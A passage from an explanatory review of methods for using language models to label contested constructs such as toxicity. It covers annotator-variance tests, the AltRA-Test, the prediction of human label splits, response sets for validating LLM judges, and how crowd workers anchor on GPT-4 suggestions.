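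They propose a test for telling these situations apart and apply it to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had labelled whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other and explained each label. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. The variance in these judgements was 0.94 between sentence pairs, 1.16 between judges, 0.02 between writers, and 0.23 between combinations of writer and judge.

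Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than one shared truth, but their figures support this only weakly. By their own rule, this conclusion requires the differences between writers and between particular combinations to be much larger than the differences between sentence pairs, and both are smaller. The results mainly show that some sentence pairs are harder than others and that some people judge more strictly. The test is still useful, but it needs people to return and judge one another's labels, and four people are too few to reveal distinct communities of interpretation.

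### Naming the panel

A researcher can define exactly what to estimate, such as the share of posts that most of a panel of five American crowd workers would call toxic under given guidelines. That share has a correct value even if the panel is divided. For the Brexit tweets, the researcher could run one correction with the Muslim immigrants' labels and another with the other group's. The gap between the two estimates would show how the groups' judgments differ.

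Two tests check whether a model can stand in for one of several human labellers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out each labeller in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least about as well as the missing person did. It requires everyone to have labelled the same texts, but *AltRA-Test* does not. *AltRA-Test* repeatedly draws texts and at least three human labels for each, replaces one human label with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The model passes if alpha does not fall by more than a margin, normally a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). If the human alpha is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so alpha may fall to 0.34.

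In that study, 18 models took the test on up to 20 collections. They passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and collection, and in 47% when each model used the best of five prompting techniques. Some of this increase may be luck, since five attempts give a model more chances to pass. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

Passing the test means less on contested tasks. The researchers recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2. In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people without detailed guidelines barely reached that level or missed it. Even above that level, a model that always sides with the majority can raise the panel's agreement and pass easily, so *AltRA-Test* includes a version that tests each group of labellers separately. *Large Language Model Hacking* also found that models that passed the older test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

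### Predicting how people would split

A model can predict what share of people would choose each label instead of giving a single label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models of the same size, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The reasoning models had learned to think at length by solving problems with checkable answers.

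The table covers only texts on which at least a third of people chose the minority label. It shows the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who gave a certain label, calculated from published results for five sets of labels and prompts without examples.

| Who made the prediction | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Chat models, answering directly | 26 points |
| Chat models, reasoning step by step first | 21 points |
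| Reasoning models | 25 points |
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on human labels | 16 points |

Reasoning models were worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. With examples in the prompt, reasoning models were the worst of the three kinds of language model. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the reasoning and chat models differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. This may be because reasoning models are trained on problems with one right answer.

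None of the language models did well on these texts. Between a third and two thirds of people had chosen each label, so always guessing 50% would have missed by at most 17 points. The models apparently did not detect that the texts were contested. On randomly selected texts, neither reasoning nor chat models were consistently better. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, and smaller related models, so newer models may do better.

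The small trained model did best on most collections, but it had learned from thousands of texts with several human labels each, so predicting the split doesn't remove the need for human labels. A researcher who asks a model for a split should ask for the percentage directly, because in almost every comparison this predicted human disagreement better than counting the model's answers over ten runs.

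### Accepting more than one label

One person may also find two labels reasonable. If labellers must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a comment is toxic, two people with identical views can give opposite answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare such forced choices with response sets, in which labellers mark every answer they consider reasonable. They prove that nobody can reconstruct the response sets from forced choices unless the answer options include the combinations, such as a "maybe" that means "both are reasonable".

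In their simulations, forced choices gave lower estimates of how common qualities such as toxicity are, because people who would have accepted "yes" sometimes picked "no". With the missing option added, one label per text was as useful for choosing a judge as three labels per text without it.

They then used real toxicity labels to choose among five judges. People had labelled comments "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "hard to say", but the data combined the last two labels. Nobody had asked which other answers these people would have accepted, so the researchers tried several assumptions. If 20% or fewer of the people in the combined group would also have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched people's decisions to allow or suppress a comment. At 30%, Claude still scored highest on the usual agreement measures, but it matched 55% of the decisions while Mistral Small matched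 84%. This is the basis for the paper's claim that standard validation can select a judge that is 34% worse.

The 34% depends on an assumption that nobody has checked. Mistral Small's match also rose from 6% under one assumption to 100% under another, which suggests that it flagged nearly every comment and would be of little use to a platform. Which model is the best judge can depend on a fact about the labellers that forced choices do not record, so it is worth collecting response sets for at least part of the sample.

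### Labels made with the model's suggestions in view

A researcher might save time by having people check the model's labels instead of labelling from scratch. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to assign themes to 200 quotations from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each quotation, either without help or with GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, as text identified as coming from AI, or already selected on the screen.

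| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the majority of people | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The workers didn't get faster, but most of those who saw suggestions felt more confident. The theme "basing decisions on data" appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times when people saw GPT-4's suggestions as text. This took it from the least common motivation for getting vaccinated to tied for second most common.

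Some of the suggestions may have been good, since the unaided workers agreed only modestly on a long list of themes. But when other workers saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, its F1 against their labels rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models agreed at only 0.62, so workers seem to have moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw.

Labels made with model suggestions cannot serve as an independent check on the model. If labellers in forum B saw the model's labels and accepted four out of five of its mistakes, the correction would move the estimated share of toxic posts from 25.6% to 24.5% instead of 20%. The reference sample therefore has to come from people who have not seen the model's labels. Labels made with suggestions can still replace the model labels if a blind sample is used to correct them. Schroeder and colleagues tested only crowd workers, and experts may resist suggestions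 better.

### Should models label contested constructs at all?

Camuffo and colleagues advise against using model labels where experts substantively disagree, for culturally sensitive material, and for high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as hiring. If researchers use a model in these settings anyway, it should only give advice, under strict human oversight. The experiment with suggestions shows that such oversight is hard to arrange, because people who review a model's advice tend to adopt it.

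One answer is that human labels also depend on the instructions and on who gives the labels. When a study corrects model labels using a blind human sample, the human panel defines the construct and the model only makes the estimate more precise. On this view, the advice applies to uncorrected model labels, and a study can safely use a model if it names its panel and corrects the model's labels towards the panel's.

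This answer is convincing for averages and comparisons between groups, but the benefit of adding the model's labels shrinks as disagreement grows, because labels that depend more on who gives them are harder for any model to predict. If the model in forum B had a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20% against the panel, 200 human labels plus the model's labels would be as informative as about 220 human labels, instead of 290. When people disagree strongly about a construct, the researcher might do nearly as well without the model.

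The corrections also don't help with decisions about single texts. A platform deciding whether to remove a post cannot act on a pseudo-label of 2.5, and a reliable estimate of how common toxicity is doesn't show which posts are toxic. The warning from Camuffo and colleagues still applies to these decisions, unless the platform has a codebook detailed enough to settle the case.
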